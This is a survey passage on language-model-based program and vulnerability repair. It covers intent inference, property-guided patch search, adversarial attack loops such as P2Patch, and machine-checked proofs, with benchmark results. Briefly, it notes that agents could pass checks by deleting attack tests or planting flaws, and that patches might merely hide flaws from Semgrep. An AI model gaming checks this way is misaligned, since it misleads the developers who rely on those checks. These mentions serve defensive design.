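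Before a repair agent receives a plan, an assessor checks it. The assessor is the same language model in a separate call, which is given the evidence and the plan but not the reasoning behind the plan. It checks that the evidence supports every claim, that the proposed edit locations fit the code, that the plan covers all the failing tests and known discrepancies, and that the instructions are specific enough to follow. For a bug in the Closure Compiler, the first plan referred to a call that didn't exist in the code, got a type wrong and left out one of two failing tests. The assessor found all three errors, and the model corrected them. If no version passes within three rounds, BRIEF discards the plan and the repair agent works without one.

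BRIEF's plans are written in structured prose rather than formal logic, so no machine can run a plan against a patch or prove that the patch satisfies it. The assessor is also the same model that wrote the plan, so it can share the same misunderstandings, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

The plans still helped a great deal. Su and colleagues tried BRIEF on all 835 bugs in a release of Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs, with two repair agents and two language models. In each of the four combinations it added between 117 and 197 correct repairs. For RepairAgent with the model GPT-6-Luna, the researchers also measured how the number of correct repairs grew as they added parts of BRIEF:

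| What RepairAgent received | Correct repairs |
|---|---|
| Its usual inputs | 59 |
| The raw evidence as well | 127 |
| The evidence turned into a plan | 216 |
| A plan that had been through assessment | 256 |

The plan used only evidence that RepairAgent had already received in raw form, so the rise from 127 to 216 came from interpreting that evidence. This supports Roychoudhury's view that an agent needs to infer intent explicitly rather than just collect evidence of it.

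It gives weaker support to the claim that agents can do without adequate tests. When Su and colleagues removed one source of evidence at a time from the full system, correct repairs fell to 113 without documentation, 91 without the surrounding code and 82 without the failing tests. The failing tests helped most, but a developer who has only a user's complaint doesn't have them.

An accepted plan also does not guarantee a correct patch. With GPT-6-Luna, the assessor accepted 97.4% of RepairAgent's plans, but only 31.5% of those led to a correct patch. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it accepted 29.5% of the plans, and 64.6% of those led to a correct patch.

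Defects4J is public, so the models may have seen its fixes during training. To check whether this affected their results, Su and colleagues tested BRIEF with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 41 Java bugs that postdate the model's release. BRIEF raised the number of correct repairs from 5 to 8 for one repair agent, RepairAgent, and from 13 to 16 for the other, ReinFix. They conclude that leaked fixes had little effect on their main results, but three extra repairs per agent are too few to establish that. The relative gains were also smaller than on Defects4J, where correct repairs with the same model roughly tripled for RepairAgent and rose by 61% for ReinFix.

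BRIEF gives the repair agent a single plan, even if the evidence fits several intentions. *Adversarial Reasoning for Repair Based on Inferred Program Intent* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes AdverIntent-Agent, which has a language model propose three competing hypotheses about the intent. In one example, a function should return 1 for the string "aBCdEf". It might be meant to count all capital vowels, or only those in the first, third, fifth and so on positions, and both readings give 1. The agent therefore writes tests that distinguish the hypotheses. For "AeioOU", the first reading gives 3 and the second gives 2. The agent then writes patches for each hypothesis and uses the developers' tests to eliminate what it can. In a sample of 300 Defects4J bugs, GPT-4o's first hypothesis matched the intent behind the developers' fix 62.0% of the time, and at least one of the three matched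 81.7% of the time, although GPT-4o also judged the matches. The extra hypotheses raised the number of correct repairs only from 36 to 43, so knowing the intent was often not enough to produce a correct patch.

### Executable scenarios

A scenario describes a situation and its expected result in a fixed pattern of Given, When and Then lines. Once someone has written code to connect these lines to the program, a tool can run the scenario as a test. In *Project Prometheus*, Wang and Huang (2026) used Gemini 3.0 Pro to infer scenarios from failing tests and the code, and Qwen-3.0-Coder to write the patches.

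One of the bugs was in Mockito, a Java library for testing. A class in Mockito failed to load in any program that didn't include JUnit, a separate testing library. One scenario, in simplified form, was:

```
Given an environment without JUnit
When a program loads VerificationOverTimeImpl
Then loading succeeds
```

Without scenarios, Qwen deleted the code that caught a JUnit error. The class then loaded, but Mockito no longer handled failed checks properly. Another scenario required Mockito to catch the error and keep retrying up to a time limit. With the scenarios, Qwen's patch removed the dependence on JUnit and kept the error handling.

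Working alone, Qwen fixed 520 of 680 Defects4J bugs. Wang and Huang then gave it scenarios for the remaining 160, and it fixed 119. This result measures the value of correct intent rather than inferred intent, because Wang and Huang accepted a scenario only if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the developer's own fix, which doesn't exist yet when a real bug needs fixing. They also told Qwen which file to edit. They present the experiment as an upper bound on what this method could achieve. Qwen might also have fixed some of the 119 bugs without a scenario, since this was its second attempt at them.

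The result suggests that a model can often write the fix once it has a correct description of what the code should do. Getting that description is harder. Wang and Huang propose that developers review the scenarios, which are usually under ten lines long and should be easier to read than a patch. They also suggest checking only that a scenario fails on the buggy program, but a scenario that describes the wrong behaviour could fail on that program too.

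Even with the developer's fix available, validating the scenarios used about 58% of the text that the models processed in a sample of runs, while inferring them used about 6%. Validation used so much partly because many of the old Java projects were difficult to build. Scenarios also can't express some of what developers intend. One fix depended on a change to a program's data storage format, and a description of the program's visible behaviour couldn't capture that.

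### Property-based tests that describe the bug

AutoCodeSherpa does not need the developer's fix, or even a failing test. Kang and colleagues designed it to work from an issue and the buggy program, and to describe the bug instead of the correct behaviour. Its description consists of three kinds of condition:

- The input condition, I, covers the inputs that trigger the bug.
- The infection condition, F, describes the faulty state inside the program at a particular line.
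- The output condition, O, describes the visible fault.

Let B be the buggy program, and let B₁ be the part of it that runs before the chosen line. The conditions should then satisfy these Hoare triples:

{I} B {O}

{I} B₁ {F}

{not I} B₁ {not F}

Every input that satisfies I leads to the fault. F is true at the chosen line for those inputs and false for all others. After a correct fix, inputs that satisfy I should no longer lead to O.

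Kang and colleagues illustrate the construction with an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy failed to evaluate one user-defined function inside another. If f squares a number and g doubles it, f(g(2)) should be 16, but SymPy returned f(g(2)) unchanged.

An agent first lists concrete inputs that should trigger the bug, with the actual and expected result for each. For SymPy, the list included g(f(2)), which should be 8. The agent then generalises these examples into a property-based test. The input condition became "f(g(x)), for whole numbers x within a certain range", and the output condition became "the result is still an expression instead of a number". AutoCodeSherpa runs the test on the buggy program to confirm that the fault occurs.

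This first version may cover some inputs that fail for a reason unrelated to the issue, in which case the agent tightens the input or output condition to exclude them. It may also cover inputs that don't fail at all, in which case the agent tightens the input condition until every input it tries triggers the fault. The agent doesn't loosen the output condition to make those inputs count as failures, because a looser condition might also match the behaviour of a correct program.

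To find the infection condition, AutoCodeSherpa reuses AutoCodeRover's search to find suspicious functions, then selects lines that all the triggering inputs reach. A language model proposes a condition for each line. The system checks that the condition is true for the triggering inputs it has sampled and false on tests unrelated to the bug. If a condition fails either check, the system allows up to five revisions. In the SymPy example, the condition was that the argument of a function is itself a function. This identified the cause, since the code couldn't handle such an argument and fell through to its error handling. The checks cover only a sample of inputs, so they don't prove the Hoare triples.

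With GPT-5-mini, AutoCodeSherpa produced a property-based test for 433 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people screened to remove unsolvable issues. Of those tests, 85.7% had a correct input condition and 79.0% had a correct output condition. Of the 1,001 infection conditions it produced, 79.7% were correct. Both the input and output conditions were correct for 318 issues, or 73.4% of the tests and 63.6% of all 500 issues. Refinement mattered a good deal, since only 51.6% of the first drafts were correct.

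Because the tests are executable, they can filter patches. If a patched program still shows the fault on some input that satisfies I, AutoCodeSherpa rejects the patch. Kang and colleagues applied this to 396 of SpecRover's patches, of which 151 were correct and 245 incorrect, and compared it with tests by SpecRover itself and by OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent:

| Source of the test | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches rejected |
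|---|---|---|
| AutoCodeSherpa | 105 | 19 |
| OpenHands | 47 | 15 |
| SpecRover | 29 | 4 |

AutoCodeSherpa rejected 123% more incorrect patches than OpenHands, the best alternative. But it let through 140 incorrect patches, slightly more than half of all the patches it passed. It is a useful filter, but passing it is not enough reason to accept a patch.

The 140 misses are the best evidence on whether issues contain the developer's intent. For 53 of them, the test checked only that an error had gone away. For another 51, the issue described the faulty behaviour but not exactly what should replace it. In the remaining 36, the patch dealt with the reported problem, but the developers' fix also made changes that the issue didn't mention. In those last two groups, 62% of the misses, the issue didn't contain all the information the agent needed. The project's existing tests might have caught 11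 of these patches.

The conditions can also help an agent write a patch. Kang and colleagues had a language model turn them into an English explanation and gave this to Agentless, a simple agent that follows a fixed series of steps. The share of its patches that were plausible rose from 29.2% to 47.0%, though some of these patches may still be incorrect. The researchers chose Agentless because it is sensitive to the quality of its input, so a stronger agent might gain less. For nearly half of the 30 bugs they examined that Agentless still couldn't fix, the explanation described how the bug arose but not what the program should do instead.

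### Logical formulas inside the program

AutoCodeSherpa's infection conditions are logical formulas that describe faulty states. *Enhancing Program Repair with Specification Guidance and Intermediate Behavioral Signals* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) presents SpecTune, which instead uses formulas that describe the states the developer intended. A language model reads a description of the task, chooses several checkpoints in the buggy program, and writes postconditions that should be true at those checkpoints.

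The model may get these wrong, so SpecTune calculates two numbers for each postcondition s:

α(s) = passing tests on which s is true / passing tests that reach the checkpoint

β(s) = failing tests on which s is true / failing tests that reach the checkpoint

A low α suggests the postcondition is mistaken, since it is false on runs that gave the right answer. A high β means the postcondition doesn't help to find the bug. The formula "true", for instance, has an α and a β of 1. SpecTune keeps postconditions with a high α and a low β.

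One of the buggy programs takes the lengths of four sticks and prints "TRIANGLE" if any three of them can form a triangle. If none can, it should print "SEGMENT" if two sticks together are exactly as long as a third, and "IMPOSSIBLE" otherwise. For the branch that prints "SEGMENT", the model wrote the postcondition that some three sticks satisfy p + q = r. This postcondition was true on all 18 passing tests that reached the branch and false on all 7 failing tests that did, so α was 1 and β was 0. This showed that the program was entering the branch when it shouldn't, and the faulty line was indeed the condition guarding the branch.

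Le-Anh and colleagues compared SpecTune with two systems that use prose, on 180 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems. In the simplest setting, Qwen3-235B's fixes passed all the tests in 73.8% of attempts with SpecTune. The rate was almost as high, 72.6%, with HoarePrompt, which has a model reason in prose about the program's state, but only 48.8% with a cut-down version of SpecRover. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 47.3% with SpecTune and 40.2% with HoarePrompt. The advantage of formulas over prose therefore seems to depend on the model and on the quality of the prose.

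The contest problems were also unusually favourable to SpecTune, because each came with a clear description and at least 50 tests. An issue in a large project may have neither. Without enough passing tests, α can't distinguish a correct formula from a mistaken one, so a developer has to read the formula and judge whether it is correct.

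## Using a property to steer a language model's search for a patch

SemFix and ExtractFix build each patch out of the condition they have computed, so the condition controls what they write. A language model can write any change to any file, and it may ignore a condition in its instructions. A property can still influence its search in four ways. Take the earlier program that writes to cell 2n + 1 of a 16-cell buffer, which is safe only if 0 ≤ n ≤ 7:

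| Use of the property | In the buffer example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow down where to edit | Show the model the functions that set n. | Nothing. The model can still write a wrong patch there. |
| State a requirement | Tell the model that n must be from 0 to 7 at the write. | Nothing. The model can ignore the requirement or misapply it. |
| Supply counterexamples | Tell the model that its patch still fails on n = −1. | The final patch handles every counterexample the search found. |
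| Rank candidates or reward training | Generate five patches and keep the one that scores best. | The patch beat the other four, but all five may be wrong. |

The value of a counterexample search or a ranking depends on the check it uses. A check that runs the program on chosen inputs shows only that the patch works on those inputs. An SMT solver can cover every n, but it proves only the property as written, so it would accept a patch that deletes the write.

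### Narrowing down where to edit

A crash report shows where the program failed, but the mistake is often elsewhere. *Well Begun is Half Done* (Ye, Sun et al., 2025) presents LoopRepair, which starts its search by analyzing the PoC's path through the program. The analysis marks data from the PoC as tainted, along with every value the program computes from it. The statements that handle tainted data, from the point where it enters to the crash, form the taint trace. Symbolic execution along the same path gives, for each suspicious place, a constraint that would prevent the crash, much like the conditions ExtractFix computes.

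A language model then predicts which lines to change, since these often differ from the faulty line. In one Linux driver, the faulty line put a buffer in a part of memory that the hardware could not safely write to. The developers' fix removed that line and added code in three other places to allocate the buffer elsewhere, check that the allocation worked and release the memory afterwards. A model given only the faulty line added a check on the buffer's size, which did not fix the vulnerability.

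With GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, LoopRepair produced plausible patches for 27 of 40 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, and 15 of the patches were correct. CrashRepair, which uses the same kind of constraint but no language model, also produced 27 plausible patches, but only 5 were correct. Line prediction explains little of the difference, since LoopRepair still produced 13 correct patches without it. Ye and colleagues excluded another 13 vulnerabilities because the analysis could not locate them.

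That last problem proved serious when Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, ran LoopRepair on 178 other vulnerabilities. LoopRepair's symbolic execution engine, KLEE, compiled on 68 of the programs and gave usable output on 5. Their own system, Kumushi, collects evidence about which functions are likely to contain the root cause, without using symbolic execution or computing a logical condition.

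Kumushi first runs a fuzzer for 12 hours to turn the PoC into a family of inputs that still crash the program, usually because of the same bug. It records which functions run on the way to each crash. It then adds functions from the crash report and functions that handle related data. Each function gets a score for each kind of evidence, and Kumushi combines the scores s₁, s₂ and so on with this formula:

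score = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

If a program crashes because it uses memory it has already released, a function that was running at the time of the crash scores 0.85. If the function also released the memory, it might score 0.95 for its part in the memory's history. Its combined score is then 1 − 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.9925. Several records of the same event count as one kind of evidence, so repetition can't push a function to the top. The model receives the source code of the 20 highest-ranked functions before it starts work.

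Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with three other systems, all running on GPT-5.2. PatchAgent is a repair agent that reads the crash report and browses the code, and Codex is OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. A patch counted as plausible if it stopped the PoC, passed the developers' tests and survived 12 hours of fuzzing based on the PoC.

| System | Plausible patches, out of 178 | Average cost per vulnerability |
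|---|---|---|
| Codex | 153 (86.0%) | $0.86 |
| Kumushi | 152 (85.4%) | $4.02 |
| PatchAgent | 128 (71.9%) | $0.16 |
| LoopRepair | 4 (2.2%) | $0.30 |

LoopRepair's result provides little evidence about whether constraints help a model, because the model rarely received any. It does show that constraints are hard to obtain for ordinary C and C++ projects.

Codex matched Kumushi on these checks without help finding the bug. But when security researchers compared the patches without knowing which system wrote them, they preferred Kumushi's for 68 vulnerabilities and Codex's for 39, and rated them equal for 37. Kumushi's prompt also included advice on writing a good fix, which Codex did not get, so better locations may not explain the whole preference.

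Two of the cases show the value and limits of a good starting point. In the audio library libsndfile, a malformed file could specify a block size that made the decoder write past the end of its buffer. Codex worked out the condition that a valid block size must satisfy, but after reading more of the code, it dropped most of the condition and added checks around the individual writes. Kumushi ranked the function that reads the block size near the top of its list, and its patch enforced the condition in that function.

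Kumushi did worse on a bug in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby language. The interpreter's compiler had produced faulty instructions long before the crash, and none of Kumushi's evidence pointed to the compiler. Codex wrote its own tool to decode the instructions and found the cause.

### Giving the model a requirement

Codex's lapse on libsndfile is a reminder that a model can know the right condition and still not enforce it. Stating the condition as an explicit requirement makes this less likely. BRIEF's repair plans do so in prose. ContraFix, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *CONTRAFIX*, works out a more precise condition by comparing runs that crash with runs that don't:

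1. A language model makes small changes to the PoC. Some of the variants still cause the same crash, and others run safely.
2. ContraFix keeps a safe variant for comparison only if it passes through the same part of the code as the crash. A file that the program rejects at once is safe too, but it shows nothing about the bug.
3. It records the values of relevant variables at a point that both runs reach.
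4. It looks for a relation between the variables that is true in the safe runs and false in a crashing one.
5. A model writes a patch from a short specification that gives the relation, the evidence for it and the places that may need to enforce it.

Suppose that just before the program reads from a buffer, a safe run has idx = 15 and cap = 16, and a crashing run has idx = 16 and cap = 16. The relation idx < cap holds in the safe run but not in the crashing one, and it is also the right rule for a buffer with cap cells. But idx ≠ 16 also separates the two runs, much as `c != 4` satisfied SemFix's tests. ContraFix is more likely to choose a sensible relation because it looks for ones that usually matter in security bugs, such as the one between an index and a capacity. Liu and colleagues present the relation as guidance for the patch and don't claim to have proved it.

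Liu and colleagues tested ContraFix with GPT-5-mini on two benchmarks. SEC-Bench contains 200 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. A patch resolves one if the proof of concept no longer triggers a sanitizer error and the regression tests still pass. ContraFix resolved 184 of the 200, or 92.0%. The other benchmark, *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), covers programs in Go, Python and JavaScript, where many vulnerabilities don't cause a crash. It checks each patch by running an exploit and the project's unit tests against the patched program. ContraFix resolved 166 of the 225 vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues could run, or 73.8%. The best system Wei and colleagues tried in 2025 resolved 23.0%.

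On SEC-Bench, comparing runs raised the share of vulnerabilities the system resolved from 48.0% to 74.8%, averaged over three trials. Adding a store of lessons from earlier repairs raised the average to 91.8%. Liu and colleagues also gave a model the vulnerable function and a constraint of the kind CrashRepair computes, and this setup resolved only 29.0%. It cost about one cent per vulnerability, compared with 32 cents for ContraFix, so it probably did much less work. Still, a constraint alone doesn't determine where to enforce it or how to preserve the program's normal behaviour.

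Both benchmarks test patches on only a limited set of inputs, so Liu and colleagues had two reviewers read all 184 patches that passed SEC-Bench. The reviewers judged 107 (58.2%) correct. Another 44 blocked the PoC but did not enforce the same rule on related paths, and 33 broke or rejected legitimate behaviour. For example, one patch to the image library OpenJPEG stopped the attack by requiring three numbers in a file's header to be on the same line, but valid files may spread them over several lines. The best rival, Agenticrepair with the stronger GPT-5.2, produced 47 correct patches out of 150 that passed.

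A requirement can also determine which past fixes the model sees. *Not Just Any Example* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts vulnerabilities into 12 classes by the security requirement they violate, such as keeping memory operations within bounds or releasing resources. For each new vulnerability, the system finds the kinds of fix most common for its class and shows the model three examples. The class is a useful guide in some cases. For instance, fixes that release or clean up a resource made up 67.8% of patches in the resource class but 2.2% of other patches.

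The class doesn't determine which fix is right. The researchers found three fixes for out-of-bounds access that reflect the choices in the buffer example. One made Linux code reject a number that was too large. Another enlarged a security library's table to 256 entries because the number was valid. The third, in a different part of Linux, corrected the search that produced the number.

The researchers gave four models three attempts at each of 291 vulnerabilities and counted a vulnerability as repaired if any attempt succeeded:

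| Examples in the prompt | Average repair rate |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Three random fixes | 36.9% |
| Three fixes chosen by violated requirement | 48.5% |
| Three fixes chosen by similarity of code changes | 49.2% |

Relevant examples clearly helped. But choosing them by the violated requirement did no better than choosing them by similarity, so the table doesn't show that the requirement itself caused the gain. Both methods also used the developer's own fix to find similar examples, and that fix isn't available when a new vulnerability needs a patch. Some of the gain remained when the models' own draft fixes were used instead. In a comparison that left out examples from related projects, choosing by requirement beat random choice by 8.3 percentage points with the developer's fix and by 4.4 with a draft. One of the four models, GPT-6 Luna, also judged all the patches by reading them,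 without running any. The researchers reviewed a sample of 60 patches it had accepted and agreed that 55 blocked the attack.

### Driving the next attempt with counterexamples

A counterexample is harder for a model to ignore than an instruction, because the system can keep rejecting patches until one handles it. The loop is short:

```
attacks = [poc]
patch = revise_until_blocked(first_draft, attacks)
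for round in range(4):
    attack = search_for_bypass(patch)
    if attack is None:
        break
    attacks.append(attack)
    patch = revise_until_blocked(patch, attacks)
```

ExtractFix uses an SMT solver for `search_for_bypass`. If the solver finds no bypass, the property holds on every path the analysis covers. But most vulnerabilities don't come with a formula that a solver can use. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) replaces the solver with a second coding agent that tries to attack the patched program. If this agent finds no attack, it may have missed one.

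The researchers illustrate the need for such a search with a mistake by human developers. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder, but if an archive contained a file named `../escape.txt`, the library wrote that file outside the folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path must start with the folder's path. If the folder is `/tmp/x/target`, the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` passes this check because it starts with the same characters, but it leads to a different folder. Rerunning the original attack would not have exposed this gap, which the developers closed in 2025 by adding a separator to the end of the folder's path before comparing.

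P2Patch starts from a description of the weakness and its likely location. The attacking agent must first produce a working proof of concept (PoC), and the patching agent writes a fix. The attacking agent then reads the patch and looks for another way to exploit the same weakness. Each attack that works becomes a permanent requirement for the patch. To save effort, P2Patch checks each revision against only the newest attack and the original PoC, then reruns all the attacks at the end.

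A separate program, rather than either agent, runs each attack and records whether it succeeded, was blocked by the patch, or was inconclusive. If a patch breaks the build, for instance, the attack can't run, and a system with only two outcomes might record it as blocked. P2Patch also undoes any change the attacking agent makes to the product code and any change the patching agent makes to the attacks. Otherwise the attacking agent could add a vulnerability and then exploit it, and the patching agent could pass by deleting the attacks.

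Iranmanesh and colleagues ran P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java programs and 41 in C or C++, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original PoC. A system that tested patches only against the original PoC would have accepted all 41 of those patches. Every new attack worked against the patch at the time, but the researchers did not automatically check that each was different in kind from the previous ones, so some may be variations on the same gap.

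Blocking the attacks that the loop itself found would be weak evidence that the final patches were better. The researchers therefore wrote separate attacks by hand, which the agents never saw, and sorted them into two groups:

- **Fix-closed attacks** work on the vulnerable program but not on the version with the developers' official fix.
- **Residual attacks** work on both versions, so they exploit gaps that the official fix left open.

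For each vulnerability and each group, coverage is the share of attacks that the patch blocks, leaving out inconclusive runs. A system that produces no accepted patch gets a coverage of 0. The researchers then average over the vulnerabilities. They compared P2Patch with the same model working from the same description in a single pass, without a PoC:

| Measure | Vulnerabilities | Single pass | P2Patch |
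|---|---|---|---|
| Fix-closed coverage | 101 | 0.781 | 0.847 |
| Residual coverage | 40 | 0.421 | 0.625 |

Fix-closed coverage rose for 17 vulnerabilities, fell for 3 and stayed the same for 81. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which seems a small price for the extra coverage when attackers can reach the code.

Most of the gain came from the search for new attacks rather than from the original PoC. Giving the model a PoC to block raised fix-closed coverage by 0.027 and residual coverage by 0.050, but neither change was statistically significant. The search added another 0.038 and 0.154, both significant, and did not lower any patch's coverage. In one case, the PoC led the model to fix only one route to the flaw, so the patch covered less than the single-pass patch. The attacking agent then found no bypass, so the search did not lead the model to widen its fix.

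The result held across four models from different developers, with 31% to 47% of runs producing a bypass. GLM 5.2 did best, with a fix-closed coverage of 0.921 and a residual coverage of 0.795. In 12 of its runs, it used all four rounds of attack, so a longer search might have found more gaps.

Iranmanesh and colleagues also tested LoopRepair against their hand-written attacks, this time with Claude Haiku 4.5. LoopRepair's check, which uses a single crashing input, accepted patches for 30 of 40 vulnerabilities. Only 10 of the 39 vulnerabilities they could score had a patch that blocked every fix-closed attack. LoopRepair keeps trying until a patch passes a fixed check, while P2Patch makes its check stricter whenever it finds a new attack.

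P2Patch never writes down the property it enforces. The attacking agent works from a description of the weakness, and each attack tests one way of exploiting it. This lets the method handle flaws that are hard to express as formulas, but the researchers describe the result as hardening within a limited budget, not as proof. The attacks can't show whether a patch has broken legitimate behavior, so P2Patch relies on the project's tests for that. In the experiment, two people also reviewed every patch before accepting it.

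### Ranking patches and rewarding training

A property can also help choose among patches a model has already written. AutoCodeSherpa's tests reject any patch that still shows the fault. But if every patch fails, a filter doesn't help decide which one to improve, so LoopRepair ranks the failed patches.

In each round, LoopRepair generates five patches. If none stops the PoC, it discards any that appear to have introduced a new vulnerability, then measures how much of the taint trace still runs in each of the others:

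taint statement coverage = statements run in the taint trace / total statements

It continues from the patch with the highest value. Ye and colleagues reason that this patch has affected the attack most, even though it hasn't stopped it. The ranking mattered much more than predicting lines. Without the ranking, the number of correct patches fell from 15 to 7.

The reason the ranking works is less clear. Of the 27 plausible patches, 23 added an `if` block, and adding one tends to raise the coverage score. The score may therefore reflect a common form of fix rather than how close a patch is to being right. It also cannot show whether the condition inside the block is complete. One patch for LibTIFF stopped the PoC but was still wrong, because it checked that a pointer wasn't null but not that a value was small enough for its type.

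*SYNTHFIX* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses checks both to train a model and to select its patches. SynthFix scores each patch on whether it parses, whether a code analyser still finds the vulnerability, and whether it passes the available tests. During training, the model either imitates known fixes or receives the score as a reward, and a small second model selects the method for each batch. To fix a new bug, the trained model writes 16 patches and SynthFix picks the one with the best score.

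Most of the benefit came from choosing among several generated patches. Of 389 bugs in C programs, the smallest model fixed 45 after ordinary training on known fixes, 41 after training on rewards alone, and 50 after training on a mix of the two. Choosing among 16 patches for each bug raised the number to 66, though a perfect choice among the same patches would have fixed 86. All the models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, so a much stronger model might gain less.

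The evidence on security is weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested only 16 vulnerabilities, most of which let an attacker insert commands into a database query. They counted a vulnerability as fixed if the analyser Semgrep no longer reported it, but Semgrep's reports were also part of the score used to train the model and select patches. A patch that merely hides the flaw from Semgrep would therefore do well in training and selection, and would then be counted as a fix.

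## The case for machine-checked proof of a patch

P2Patch's attacking agent could search for inputs that got past a patch, but an input it never tried might still have worked. More testing leaves fewer inputs untried, but it can cover them all only if the program has few enough for a machine to run. A proof can cover every permitted input without running each one, because it relies only on the conditions that those inputs satisfy.

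Proof also suits coding agents because a simple program can check each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. An agent's proof may be clumsy and follow thirty failed attempts, but once the checker accepts it, it is as valid as an expert's. Roychoudhury and colleagues argue that code with a machine-checked proof deserves more trust than code that has only been tested. Few programmers have written such proofs because the work was slow and needed rare skills, but agents can now do much of it.

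### Two things to prove

Let P(x) mean that x is a permitted input, and R(x) that the old code behaved correctly on x. A proved fix has to meet two obligations:

1. For every x with P(x), the new code does not show the bad behaviour.
2. For every x with P(x) and R(x), the new code does the same as the old code.

The second obligation rules out a kind of patch that was a problem for ExtractFix. A patch that never writes to the 16-cell buffer prevents the overflow, but it also changes the behaviour when n is 3, which the old code handled correctly. Human developers also break working behaviour. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) cites a finding that 14.8% to 24.4% of post-release fixes to major operating systems were incorrect.

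Neither obligation determines what the program should do where the old code was wrong, such as when n is 8 in the buffer example. Specifying that behavior takes another postcondition, which has to come from the developer's intent.

### The midpoint bug

A binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the range that remains. If the range runs from position `lo` to position `hi`, the obvious code for the middle is:

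```
mid = (lo + hi) / 2
```

A 32-bit signed integer can't be larger than 2,147,483,647. If lo and hi are both 1,500,000,000, their sum is 3,000,000,000, which doesn't fit. In Java the sum wraps round to −1,294,967,296, so the computed middle is position −647,483,648. About half of all pairs with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ 2,147,483,647 overflow. But hi has to be above a billion, so tests on lists of ordinary size never expose the bug.

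The usual fix is:

```
mid = lo + (hi - lo) / 2
```

The precondition is 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. To prove that nothing overflows, take the operations in order:

1. The difference d = hi − lo is at least 0 and at most hi, so it fits.
2. Half of d, rounded down, is at least 0 and at most d.
3. Adding that to lo gives at least lo and at most lo + d, which is hi, so the result fits too.

For the second obligation, note that hi = lo + d, so lo + hi = 2lo + d. Since 2lo is even, halving it leaves no remainder, and therefore:

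⌊(lo + hi) / 2⌋ = ⌊(2lo + d) / 2⌋ = lo + ⌊d / 2⌋

The brackets mean "rounded down". The new code computes the right-hand side. The old code computed the left-hand side whenever its sum did not overflow, so the two versions agree on all those inputs.

The equation also shows that the new code returns the true midpoint where the old sum overflowed. The two obligations don't require this, since a patch that returned `lo` whenever the sum overflowed would meet both. On those ranges, however, the search would advance one position at a time. To exclude that patch, the specification needs the postcondition that mid equals ⌊(lo + hi) / 2⌋ in exact arithmetic.

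### From claims to solver queries

A program verifier doesn't have to discover this argument. It turns each claim into a search for a counterexample and passes the search to an SMT solver. Every query below also includes the precondition 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi ≤ M:

| Claim | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The old code never overflows. | lo + hi > M | lo = hi = 1,500,000,000 |
| The new code never overflows. | hi − lo > M, or lo + ⌊(hi − lo) / 2⌋ > M | No such values |
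| The versions agree where the old sum fitted. | lo + hi ≤ M, and lo + ⌊(hi − lo) / 2⌋ ≠ ⌊(lo + hi) / 2⌋ | No such values |

A result of "no such values" proves the claim. There are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ permitted pairs, so a computer testing a billion per second would need 73 years to provide the same assurance.

Loops also need a loop invariant, a property that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. For binary search on a list of n items, a suitable invariant is that lo ≥ 0 and hi < n. The verifier checks that this is true at the start, when lo = 0 and hi = n − 1. It then checks that if the invariant is true before a pass, it is still true after the search raises lo to mid + 1 or lowers hi to mid − 1. The loop continues only while lo ≤ hi, and this condition and the invariant together give the precondition that the midpoint proof needs. The two checks cover any number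 of passes, which was not possible with ExtractFix's analysis.

### Routes to a proof

In a verification-aware language, programmers write properties next to the code, and the language's own tools generate the queries. Here is the midpoint in Dafny, given a type `int32` for 32-bit integers:

```
method Mid(lo: int32, hi: int32) returns (mid: int32)
  requires 0 <= lo <= hi
  ensures mid as int == (lo as int + hi as int) / 2
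{
  mid := lo + (hi - lo) / 2;
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. The words `as int` convert a number to a type with no size limit, so the specification can't overflow. Dafny automatically checks the body for overflow.

Verus does the same job for Rust. Small functions may need little more than these lines, but large projects need invariants and lemmas, which are smaller statements proved along the way. *KVerus* (2026) describes how an engineer proving code in a Rust operating system has to find the relevant code, choose lemmas to reuse, and then repair failed proofs, some of which fail only because Verus has changed.

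Proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) can handle harder mathematics. Somebody writes the proof as a script, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. Writing these proofs has taken an enormous amount of work. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took roughly 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code, though elsewhere it puts the proofs at eight times the length of the code.

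Bounded model checking needs much less human work. It explores every behaviour of a program up to some limit, such as ten passes through each loop, and returns a counterexample if it finds a violation. If it finds none, a violation may still occur on the eleventh pass. Like symbolic execution, it scales poorly to large programs.

Equivalence checking compares the old and new versions directly, so it can address the second obligation without a full specification. Charalambous and colleagues distinguish three standards:

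- **Full equivalence:** the versions finish on the same inputs and always give the same outputs.
- **Partial equivalence:** they agree on every input on which the old version finishes.
- **Conditional equivalence:** they agree on every input on which the old version satisfied a chosen property.

The midpoint fix fails the first two because it correctly changes the answer for lo = hi = 1,500,000,000. It meets the third if the chosen property is that the old sum does not overflow. Conditional equivalence is therefore the same as the second obligation.

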